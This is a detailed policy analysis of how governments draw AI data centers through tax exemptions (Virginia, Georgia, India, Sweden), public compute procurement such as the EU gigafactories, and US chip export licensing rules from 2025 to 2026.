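Northern Virginia is the largest data center market in the world. Virginia first exempted data centers from sales tax in 2008 to attract a particular project, and broadened the exemption in 2010 after Google and Apple chose North Carolina for data centers. To qualify, a company normally has to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage.

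The exemption saved data centers an estimated $3 million in the 2010 fiscal year and $928 million in 2023. About 90% of the industry uses it. Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) reports total savings of at least $2.7 billion from 2015 to 2024, which is probably too low because the state changed how it kept records.

JLARC's 2019 report estimates that the exemption caused up to 90% of the economic activity of the data centers that used it. The auditors calculated that the exemption was worth 21% of these data centers' operating costs over twenty years, then applied a scale by the economist Timothy Bartik that relates the size of an incentive to its likely effect. But a tax of about 6% can't amount to 21% of any costs that include the taxed equipment, so the calculation must leave out most of what a data center spends. As a share of all spending, the exemption would be worth 6% at most, and the scale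 would presumably give a much lower estimate. JLARC also warns that the method ignores other reasons for choosing a site.

Company representatives told JLARC that incentives were among their top four reasons for choosing a site, and all of them said the exemption decided their choice between otherwise similar sites, though their companies benefit from it. Investment rose after Virginia extended the exemption to tenants of shared data centers, and again after it postponed the expiry date to 2035. But cloud computing was growing quickly in the same years, and JLARC acknowledges that the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

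Virginia has had little success using the exemption to steer data centers within the state. It halved the job requirement for areas with high unemployment, but by 2019 only one data center using the exemption, Microsoft's in Mecklenburg County, had gone to such an area. Many of these places lack the power, fiber connections or skilled workers that companies want.

Even if the exemption was responsible for 90% of the activity, the state got back only 72 cents in revenue for every dollar of tax it gave up. At 30%, it would have got back 24 cents. Local governments do better because they collect property tax on the buildings and equipment. Loudoun County received more than $154 million from computer equipment alone in the 2018 fiscal year.

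The exemption looks much better when judged by wages. Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026) reports that it ranked second among the state's incentives, with about $6 of labor income for every $1 of tax given up. JLARC's 2024 report estimates that the whole industry supports 74,000 jobs and adds $9.1 billion a year to Virginia's economy, mostly through construction. A typical building employs only about 50 workers once running.

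Those totals include data centers that would have come to Virginia anyway. JLARC modeled the effect of the state spending the exemption's average annual cost in 2021–23, $573 million, on other things, and found that this would support about 5,100 jobs. On these figures, the exemption would support more jobs than public spending even if it were responsible for only 7% of the industry. That threshold is probably too low, because such models generally don't account for construction workers who would have found other work, and because by 2023 the exemption cost much more than the three-year average.

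### Why other estimates differ so much

*Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) estimates that 30% of Georgia's data center activity would not have happened without the state's exemption, a much lower share than the one reported for Virginia. A 2022 Georgia study had assumed 90%, a figure it took from Virginia's 2019 report, though nobody had observed that share in Virginia.

Justice and Shepherd used a national database of data centers and a fixed-effects model, a statistical method that removes the effects of permanent differences between places, such as climate. They also accounted for changes in electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers, and for competing exemptions in nearby states. This is better evidence than a scale based on costs, but they estimated employment largely from each building's floor area, and the method can't remove the effects of everything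 else that changed at the same time as the tax, such as Atlanta's growing appeal to cloud companies. They considered other methods of establishing cause but judged them less reliable with the data available.

Georgia is estimated to have given up $474 million of state tax in 2025 and gained about $42 million from the extra activity. The annual estimates add up to a net loss of about $5 billion from 2018 to 2030, although four-fifths of that is a projection for 2025 onward.

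They nevertheless find that each dollar of lost revenue adds $2.86 to Georgia's economy, compared with $1.32 if the state had collected the dollar and spent it on public services. Both results can be true because most of the $2.86 goes to workers and businesses. But the comparison depends heavily on the 30% estimate. If the exemption caused less than about 15% of the activity, public spending would do more for the economy. Research on American business incentives in general suggests that they determine where only about 2–25% of the firms that receive them locate, so 15% is well within the plausible range.

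Some evaluations never estimate how much of the investment the tax breaks caused. A 2025 study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which Justice and Shepherd summarize, found that every dollar of tax breaks for data centers brought in about $2.10 of state and local tax. Its totals imply that it credited the tax breaks with all the tax that the industry paid. If the tax breaks had caused only 30% of the investment, the return would be about 63 cents. By contrast, a 2025 report by Good Jobs First, a research group critical of subsidies, counts the whole exemption as lost revenue. Justice and Shepherd think this implicitly assumes that the exemption caused none of the investment. The group found that at least ten states lose more than $100 million a year each, and put the total at $3.1 billion.

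The assumed share matters so much because the state gives up tax on every qualifying project, including those that would have gone ahead anyway. JLARC calculated that Virginia gave up $33 in tax for every $1,000 companies invested. The table shows what each extra $1,000 of investment would cost the state at that rate.

| Source of estimate | Share due to the tax break | Basis | Tax given up per extra $1,000 |
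|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Chamber of Commerce study | 100%, by implication | Counts all the industry's taxes | $33 |
| JLARC, 2019 | Up to 90% | Scale based on operating costs | $37 |
| Justice and Shepherd | 30% | Fixed-effects model | $110 |
| Research on business incentives in general | 2–25% | Many earlier estimates | $132–1,650 |
| Good Jobs First | 0%, by implication | Counts all lost revenue | No extra investment |

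Justice and Shepherd's estimate is the most credible of these for data centers, but it applies to one state with a booming market. Exemptions may also become less effective as more states adopt them and established clusters begin to attract companies without them.

Tax exemptions can cost far more than legislators expected. Washington State projected that its data center exemption would cost an average of $53.3 million a year in 2015–2019, but ProPublica found that it cost more than $117 million in 2023. More than 65% of the savings since 2018 went to Microsoft, which is based in the state. Washington JLARC's *Data Center Equipment* (2016) had recommended keeping the exemption because it was raising rural property values, but also advised legislators to check periodically whether the benefits still exceeded the cost.

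### Competition between states and between countries

In 2009 Apple was deciding between North Carolina and Virginia for a new data center. When Apple seemed to favor Virginia, North Carolina quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple built the data center there. Virginia then introduced its broader exemption. By 2019, 28 states had exemptions for data centers, and by 2024, 34 did.

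Once most states offer an exemption, it mainly keeps a state from losing projects to its neighbors. People in the industry told Justice and Shepherd that a tax break might not "seal the deal" but that the lack of one could "kill the deal". A state that repealed its exemption alone might therefore lose many data centers, but if all states repealed theirs together, companies would probably still build most of the same data centers somewhere in the United States.

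A tax break is likely to have less effect on a choice between countries than on a choice between American states. The states share a currency, a federal tax system and the same access to chips, so a small difference in cost can decide between two similar sites. Countries also differ in export licences, data laws and the price of power, and the wait for a grid connection can vary by years. These differences often outweigh any tax break.

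The main American tax break would not help data centers in most of Europe, where businesses can generally reclaim the value-added tax on their equipment and so already avoid the cost that Virginia's exemption removes. European governments have to rely on other measures, such as lower electricity taxes. The American exemptions also look less generous by comparison, since they partly correct a tax on business equipment that many other countries do not impose.

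Finally, an estimate for one state counts projects taken from other states as additional. Apple's data center was additional for North Carolina but didn't increase total capacity in the United States or across democracies. Georgia's 30% may consist largely of projects that would otherwise have gone to other American states, so it can't be used to predict how many data centers a national tax break would draw away from the UAE.

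### India's tax holiday

In February 2026 India announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data center operators that serve customers around the world. It would save an eligible 100 MW site an estimated $500 million or more, which is similar to the cost of a one-year delay. The Carnegie ranking puts India fifth, but it uses India's normal corporate tax rate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the holiday could lift India above the United States in an optimistic scenario. How much American companies gain will depend partly on how they structure their operations, which affects their US tax.

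The holiday is better targeted than Virginia's exemption in one respect. A data center that serves Indian customers may have to be in India anyway because of data rules or the need for fast responses, while one that serves the whole world could go to many countries. India gives up less by not taxing companies that would otherwise have built elsewhere. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider a twenty-year commitment especially unwise when AI may change the economy so much. If AI shifts income from wages to corporate profits, India will have given up part of its tax base just as that part becomes more important.

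Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in the state of Andhra Pradesh in October 2025, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion of investment in India that December, both before India announced the tax holiday in February 2026. The holiday can't explain those decisions unless the companies expected it. Projects announced since February are not clear evidence of its effect either, because investment was already rising. As of June 2026, India had not implemented the holiday and the eligibility conditions were not fully clear, so any data center operating by then must have been planned under the old rules.

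India might have achieved as much by building data centers a year faster, which would lift it to second place in the Carnegie ranking. Faster permits and grid connections would also help data centers that serve Indian customers, but they are harder to deliver than a tax holiday, which needs only legislation. V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy, so it is disputed whether more data centers there would strengthen democracies.

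### The end of electricity tax relief in Sweden and Finland

Ending a tax break can reveal as much about its effect on companies as introducing one, because those that came mainly for the tax savings then have a reason to stop expanding. Sweden ended its reduced electricity tax for data centers in 2023, and Finland has since ended its own.

Judging by the Carnegie figures, such a change should have only a modest effect on a new AI data center. Each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds about $59 million to the lifetime cost of a 100 MW American site, so a two-cent tax would add about $118 million, less than the cost of a three-month delay. The same tax would matter more to older data centers with cheaper equipment, because electricity is a larger share of their costs.

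At least one large AI company, Mistral, still invested in a Swedish data center in early 2026, more than two years after the tax relief ended. But it is impossible to tell from one project how many others went elsewhere. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare new construction in Sweden with construction in similar countries that kept their tax relief, excluding Swedish sites already under way in 2023. Finland's change is more recent, so its effect is harder to judge.

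### Whether subsidies are wasted on a profitable industry

Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose most of this spending. They write that subsidizing data centers' electricity "is likely to be money wasted", because any project that can get connected will earn enough without help. They add that speeding up connections puts less public money at risk than subsidies do if the AI boom turns out to be a bubble.

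Companies will build data centers somewhere because profits are high, but if they have too few chips for every good site, a modest subsidy could still decide where they build. The objection to subsidies is therefore stronger for a government that wants more compute in the world than for one that wants more at home. Even a government that wants more at home would probably gain more from shortening the wait to build, if it can, than from offering a subsidy.

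Subsidies are easier to justify when data centers benefit people other than their owners. Construction wages and local property taxes are the clearest examples, and JLARC's interviewees also thought that large data centers attract telecommunications investment and smaller firms. If hosting compute gives a democracy more influence over AI, companies have no reason to take that further benefit into account. But the size of that benefit is disputed, so it is hard to say whether it is worth $8.8 million per megawatt or almost nothing.

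A government could also reduce the cost of a subsidy by limiting it to a data center's first set of servers. Most of the economic benefit comes during construction, yet Virginia's exemption covers replacement servers for years afterward. In the sales-tax example above, replacements account for almost 60% of the total saving, so this limit would cut the exemption's cost by more than half. Companies would still notice the loss, because they typically compare costs over 15 to 20 years. JLARC's 2024 report offers a milder option, a partial exemption after 2035. A 1% tax would have raised about $160 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The report also suggests ways to get more in return for the exemption, such as requiring cleaner backup generators or noise studies.

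Another argument is that a country can't stop subsidizing while its rivals continue. American states are already in that position. Countries are under less pressure because taxes matter less when companies choose between them, but a twenty-year tax holiday worth hundreds of millions of dollars per site still puts pressure on governments with similar sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that democracies harmonize their tax systems. An agreement not to outbid one another for data centers would fit that proposal.

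The claim that the industry doesn't need public money fits hyperscalers much better than companies that borrow to build. Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers' own cash to pay for only about half of the $2.9 trillion in data center spending through 2029. Oracle has relied mainly on debt. For such companies, a delay can lead lenders to renegotiate or abandon a deal.

Expensive borrowing makes both speed and early cash more valuable. An eighteen-month delay costs about 8% of a project's value at a 6% discount rate and 13% at a 10% rate. Tax relief of $100 million a year for twelve years is worth about $840 million at 6% but only $680 million at 10%, while a grant paid at the start keeps its full value. A grant could therefore lead an indebted company to build when it otherwise would not. However, the government would be supporting the companies most likely to fail if demand for AI fell. It could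 protect itself by paying only once the chips were running, but the company would have to borrow the money until then, which would remove much of the grant's advantage.

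## Governments as builders and buyers of compute

A government can buy chips and run them itself, or promise to buy computing time from a data center that a company builds. Both give the government computing power for its own use, unlike giving a company a tax break.

A government that buys the chips itself has the most control, but it bears the whole cost and the risk that the chips lose value. If it only promises to buy computing time, the company pays for construction, and the government pays nothing until the chips are running. The company has to borrow in the meantime, but a government contract can persuade lenders that the project will have revenue. Governments can also create demand by paying for scientists to use commercial chips, or by requiring companies to process certain data inside the country. Companies bear the cost of these data-residency rules.

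### The EU's gigafactories

The largest attempt to guarantee demand is the EU's. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed a €20 billion plan for four or five "AI gigafactories" with 100,000 chips each, according to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. The Commission reported receiving 76 expressions of interest by June, covering at least three million of the latest chips. That number was unrealistic, because a 100 MW site with about 39,000 chips costs roughly $4.1 billion. At that rate, three million chips would cost more than $300 billion, about nine times what the EU now hopes to raise.

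The EU then had to change the law that governs its supercomputing body, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). The Commission proposed the change in July 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. The Commission had planned to invite bids by the end of 2025, as TelcoTitans' *EC’s AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping* notes, but did so on July 30, 2026. By then, the number of interested companies had fallen from 70 to about 10, according to Creative Collaboration's *EU AI gigafactory plan stumbles as delays alienate partners* (2026). Some would have dropped out even without the delay, because expressing interest costs almost nothing and a bid requires billions of euros in financing.

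The plan has grown to seven sites. In November 2026, von der Leyen put the cost at about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that about €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors.

Bids were first due on November 12. In October the Commission moved the deadline to December 3 after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids was less serious than it sounds, since bidders still had three weeks before the original deadline and little reason to submit early. In November the deadline for four of the seven sites moved again, to February 4, 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence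 Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some governments needed more time to approve their share of the funding.

Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the sites should be operational by mid-2028, which is more than three years after von der Leyen announced them. The four with the later deadline will probably take longer. Most of the delay comes before construction. Writing the law, agreeing on budgets and choosing the winners will have taken about two years. The winners then get up to 18 months to build, not much longer than the first building in Abilene took.

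### What the public money buys

Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the winning companies pay to build and run the sites. The EU and national governments then buy computing time for five years at a price agreed in advance. The EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match it. The table gives the minimum size of each site, in H100-equivalents, and the most the EU will pay.

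| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money for the expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Power for computing at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |

Only the first phase of the EU's AI gigafactory plan has firm funding. The EU has committed €1 billion, so with matching national money the total is at least €2 billion, about 7% of the advertised €30 billion. The other €4 billion from the EU depends on a post-2027 budget that it has not yet adopted, as the think tank Open Future points out in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

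The sites are also smaller than their name suggests. At full size, all seven together would need at least 930 MW, slightly more than the 824 MW that Epoch AI estimates for the chips already in Abilene. They would hold at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5% of the fast-growing world total that Stanford HAI reports.

The governments would buy only a small part of each site's capacity. A medium site would receive €200 million in the first phase, or €40 million a year. H100 chips cost $2.35 an hour on one-year contracts in March 2026. At that price, €40 million a year would pay for about 2,200 H100-equivalents running constantly, or 9% of the site's minimum. A large discount might double that share, but the owner would still have to find other customers for most of its chips. The guarantee therefore offers limited protection if demand for AI falls.

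Agreeing on a price five years ahead is risky for the governments as well. If rental prices fell by 20% a year, the market price in the fifth year would be 41% of the first-year price, and governments would need a discount of about a third off the first-year price to break even over the whole period. However, EuroHPC JU asks bidders for large discounts, and prices can also rise, as they did in early 2026.

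Some governments are investing more than the tender requires. Spain approved €719 million in June 2026 for a 48% stake in the company behind its bid, according to the blog post TIC's en la Web's *719 millones para la gigafactoría* (2026). Private shareholders, including Telefónica and Banco Santander, hold 51%, so the state would not control the company. The proposed site is in Móra la Nova, Catalonia, and the regional government approved the sale of the land only in November, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026).

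### What Europe has built so far

EuroHPC JU has not yet chosen any gigafactory to fund, and construction is not due to begin until 2027. It has already built a network of publicly owned supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists 12 of them, along with 19 "AI Factories", which give start-ups and small companies free support in using such machines. The most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as a medium gigafactory would have in its first phase.

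Judging by JUPITER, owning chips can be much cheaper for a government than renting them. JUPITER cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. At the March 2026 rental price, the €2 billion in firm funding for gigafactories would rent about 22,000 H100-equivalents for five years, slightly fewer than JUPITER has. The comparison favors JUPITER somewhat, because the gigafactories would have newer chips and would also provide software and ready-to-use AI models. But even at half the rental price, renting as much computing power as JUPITER has would cost about twice what JUPITER did.

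Direct purchases can be slow too. EuroHPC JU and six countries are paying €388 million for LUMI-AI, a supercomputer in Finland that the French state-owned company Bull will build with American AMD chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). EuroHPC JU invited bids in May 2025, signed the contract in August 2026 and expects to install the machine in the second half of 2027 (Hart, 2026, *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal*). Choosing a supplier took about fifteen months, longer than the thirteen months between the first land clearing and the first chips in Abilene.

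Private projects in Europe are moving faster than the EU's gigafactories. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to put 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in a data center near Paris, and it expected to start running them within months. If each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the site would have more computing power than the first phase of a medium gigafactory. Mistral's €1.2 billion project in Sweden is due to open in 2027. In Narvik, Norway, a data center planned for 100,000 chips is under construction and due to receive its first ones by the end of 2026, according to the nonprofit The Good Lobby. These dates are forecasts too, but the companies had money and sites while the EU was still inviting bids.

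### Britain, South Korea and India

Britain bought its largest AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, outright. The government chose the University of Bristol as its host in September 2023, and all 5,448 Nvidia chips were in service by July 2025. That was quick for a public project, but the machine is small. Politics can also disrupt such projects. In August 2024 a new government shelved a larger £800 million supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, then revived it ten months later with £750 million.

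South Korea's experience is a warning for the EU, because companies there turned down public money when the terms left them with much of the risk and little control. In 2025 the government invited companies to build a National AI Computing Center in which the state would hold 51%. Nobody bid in the first two rounds. Companies objected to the state's majority and to a clause that could have forced them to buy back the state's shares. The government cut its stake to below 30% and dropped the clause, and in October a group led by Samsung SDS submitted the only bid.

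India's IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, signs up private cloud companies and covers up to 40% of the computing bills of researchers and start-ups. Within about eighteen months, the companies had offered some 38,000 chips, nearly four times the original target. This was the fastest result of the three, partly because suppliers could offer chips they already owned. The total includes chips that suppliers have only promised, so the number in use may be lower.

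| Program | Government's role | Money | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | Owner | £225 million | 5,448 in service | Under 2 years |
| National AI Computing Center, South Korea | Minority shareholder | Over 2 trillion won, public and private | 15,000 planned by 2028 | About 3 years planned |
| IndiaAI Mission | Pays part of users' bills | About $1.25 billion, less than half of it for compute | About 38,000 offered by late 2025 | About 1.5 years |
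| EU gigafactories, first phase | Customer | At least €2 billion in public money | 220,000 H100-equivalents planned | Over 3 years planned |

### Whether guaranteed demand attracts data centers

Long contracts help developers build data centers. A Commission assessment cited by Open Future found that European developers often lease new data centers to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts let them recover their investment faster. A government could help developers in the same way if it bought enough capacity. The EU's purchases, at around a tenth of a site's capacity, are probably too small to have this effect on their own.

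They have still attracted some bidders. In November 2026, Nokia, Telia, Nscale and two other firms announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic gigafactory (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). But a bid is weak evidence that the program leads to new construction, because some bidders might have built data centers anyway. In that case, the government loses less than it would with a tax break, since it still receives the computing time it paid for.

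Kässi and Lehdonvirta's study suggests that data-residency rules attract data centers to economies with large consumer-facing industries but not to most other countries, where they may have done little except raise costs. The extra cost is probably modest where several cloud companies compete, since cloud prices differ little between most countries. Customers in a small country with only one local supplier could pay much more.

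Residency rules also do little to reduce dependence on American companies, which can comply by building data centers locally. A government that wants domestic owners has to ask for them explicitly, which leaves it fewer suppliers to choose from.

### What public control is worth

The best argument for slow public projects is that they serve people the market doesn't. Renting 1,000 H100 chips for a month would cost a university about $1.7 million at the March 2026 price, but researchers can instead apply for time on EuroHPC JU's machines. A government that owns a machine also decides who uses it first in an emergency.

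Gigafactories would give public users a weaker claim. If researchers need many chips at once to train a model, the owner only has to make its "best efforts" to provide them. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood notes that earlier EU programs funded national supercomputing centers, and thinks the gigafactories look more like a subsidy for private enterprise. *The AI Gigafactory* raises a similar concern, that the public would have to rely on contracts to control facilities it helped pay for.

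The gigafactories are also supposed to make Europe less dependent on American firms. A company under European control must lead each project, staff in the EU must run the critical systems, and the site's own operating data must stay under EU law. Each site should also run on European software within four years of opening. But a hyperscaler that rents part of a site can run its share without meeting most of these conditions, although the site must still screen its users.

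EuroHPC JU allows this because European demand may not fill the sites at first. Open Future objects that the customers large enough to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to be the companies whose dominance the program is meant to reduce. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) wants to exclude any bid in which a non-European hyperscaler has a dominant position. That would protect the program's purpose but could leave some sites without enough money or customers.

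Europe would still depend on American chips under either approach. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. EuroHPC JU only encourages bidders to consider European chips later.

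## Export licences for AI chips

Nearly all large AI data centers outside China run on American-designed chips, so the US government can influence where companies build by deciding who may receive the chips. It does this through export licences from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Since January 2025, the government has published a plan to cap chip exports to most of the world, dropped the plan, approved individual sales to the Gulf, and required licences for five more countries. It did not use a democracy index for any of these steps. Since November 2026, a Brazilian company has needed a licence to import advanced AI chips, while an Emirati company has not.

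### How a licence requirement affects a project

A seller that needs a licence tells BIS how many chips it wants to sell, who will receive them, and where. BIS can approve the sale, attach conditions, or refuse. It announces in advance whether it will lean toward approval, lean toward denial, or do neither ("case-by-case review").

Waiting for an export licence can delay a data center project, just as waiting for power does, so even an approval can be expensive if it comes slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million.

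Being refused a licence is a bigger risk for a company that has already built its data centre. The building and power supply for such a site cost about $1.4 billion and are worth much less without chips. A cautious company will therefore either choose a country where it needs no licence or wait for the licence before starting construction, which lengthens the project by the full duration of the review.

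Approval can come with conditions that affect an operator's business after the chips arrive. In October 2024 BIS let data center operators apply to become "validated end users", which can receive many shipments under a single approval. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that, in return, BIS could inspect the site, keep out people who work for certain countries or companies, and limit how much computing power the operator sold to them. An operator with many Chinese customers might lose more revenue by joining than it gained.

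The effect of refusing an export licence depends on how scarce chips are. During a shortage, the seller can quickly find another customer, probably in the United States, so a refusal moves computing power from one country to another. When chips are plentiful, American customers already have as many as they want, so a refusal lowers the world's total computing power instead of moving it, and American chip companies lose sales. Licensing costs the government very little in either case.

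### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was the most explicit attempt to decide by regulation where compute is located. The administration published it on January 15, 2025, five days before leaving office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but exempted some destinations and capped exports to others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted companies to build the largest clusters in countries where the risk of smuggling and misuse was low. People elsewhere could still use the most advanced models over the internet.

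The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists the partners as Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could import chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain restrictions on resale and rental. All 18 are democracies, but BIS chose them because they already worked to prevent diversion (the transfer of chips to forbidden buyers) and because their companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

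The bottom tier consisted of China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS would normally refuse applications to export chips to them. Every other country was in the middle tier, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes as running "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia".

The rule measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The newer B300 has a TPP of about 60,000, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). The table converts the limits for middle-tier countries into numbers of chips.

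| Limit in a middle-tier country | TPP | H100s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | 26,300 |
| Approved local company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 10,600 |
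| Approved local company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 84,400 |

The country cap was very low. A country's whole allocation for three years was 13,200 B300s, about a third of the roughly 39,000 chips that a 100 MW site holds in the Carnegie model. But BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips for validated end users did not count toward the cap. A single approved local company could eventually have had more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers in its country together. The caps therefore gave companies a reason to seek approval more than they limited how many chips a country could host.

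As conditions of approval, BIS required operators to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, and to report twice a year how many advanced chips they had and where. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to make sure nobody used the chips for human rights abuses or the "repression of democracy". This was the closest the rule came to a democratic standard, but it applied to how people used the chips, not to how the host country was governed. A local company could get approval only if its government had also reached an arrangement with the United States.

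BIS sized the allocations for local companies so that their clusters would stay about a year behind what the most advanced models needed. BIS wanted middle-tier countries to be able to use AI widely but not to train the best models independently.

### What the limits would have meant for one hyperscaler

Companies based in the top tier could apply for a broader approval that covered data centers almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. BIS required approved companies to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in top-tier countries and to put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

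If an American hyperscaler had 4 GW of data centers and all its chips were equally efficient, each country's share of its power would equal that country's share of its compute. The company would have to keep at least 2 GW in the United States. It could put at most 1 GW outside the top tier, with no more than 280 MW in any one of those countries. For example, it could build 280 MW each in India, Malaysia and the UAE, another 160 MW in Brazil, and 1 GW in partner countries such as Finland and Britain.

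Once the company reached the 7% limit in the UAE, it could add 100 MW there only after adding about 1.3 GW elsewhere. It would need more than 14 GW in total to have 1 GW in the UAE. If approved companies like this filled the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi without Emirati companies, they would need about 71 GW combined. Epoch AI's list of 99 large sites worldwide totals 20.4 GW.

The requirement to keep half of a company's compute in the United States would probably have changed little, because American companies already had most of theirs there. The 7% limit was much more likely to change a decision, especially for a company planning one very large foreign campus. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), SemiAnalysis expected American hyperscalers to receive most of the approvals, but not to benefit equally.

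The limits applied to shares of a company's compute, so a company could still build abroad, but how much depended on its capacity at home. They also favored large companies over start-ups, since 7% of a hyperscaler's compute is enough for a major data center.

### From caps to individual approvals

Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025. That month BIS told its officials not to enforce them and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The law firm later wrote that industry and American allies had protested. The caps never blocked a shipment, so nobody can measure how companies would have adapted to them.

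Even after the rule was dropped, older rules still required licences for chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that American companies announced a wave of Gulf deals when President Trump visited in May 2025, but the first large approvals came only that November. The Commerce Department then authorized 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 in the UAE and Humain, a state-backed AI company in Saudi Arabia.

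The figure of 35,000 is probably for each company, not a joint total. Just Security describes the chips as enough to fill a 100 MW data center in each country, and half of 35,000 chips would fill only about 45 MW.

Both companies got approval for fewer chips than they wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 a year, and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. But the approvals were generous compared with what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. If the chips are as powerful as B300s, 35,000 of them have a TPP of 2.1 billion, which is 2.7 times the rule's cap for ordinary licences in a whole country and a third more than an approved local company could have had at the end of 2025.

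In January 2026, the administration eased its restrictions on chip exports to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. The B300 remained off limits.

The decision in 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also left companies unsure whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). That requirement dated from 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of the surrounding regulations. On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that such subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are.

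On July 14, 2026, the Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the most favored group, which includes most NATO allies. After that, Emirati companies no longer needed licences for advanced chips. Just Security points out that G42 could now buy millions of them without the security conditions attached to its earlier shipments. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment.

### The November 2026 rule

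The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after BIS stopped enforcing the original. It formally rescinds the old rule and adds two kinds of licence requirement, one based on a data center's customers and the other on its location.

Export rules had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement covers every host country, including the UAE and American allies.

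"Significant" means a total of more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or 200 B300s. At the Carnegie model's rate of 39,000 chips per 100 MW, 200 chips need about half a megawatt, so a data center could cross the threshold by renting out less than 1% of a 100 MW building.

The threshold is well below what a company would need to train a leading model quickly. A cluster of 760 H100s running for a year at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed would perform about 10²⁵ operations. The Diffusion Rule controlled models trained with ten times as many operations. But the new rule is also meant to restrict running advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. A low threshold also makes it harder to divide a large order among several data centers. Morrison Foerster notes that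 operators must also add together "linked" sites that share work as a single system.

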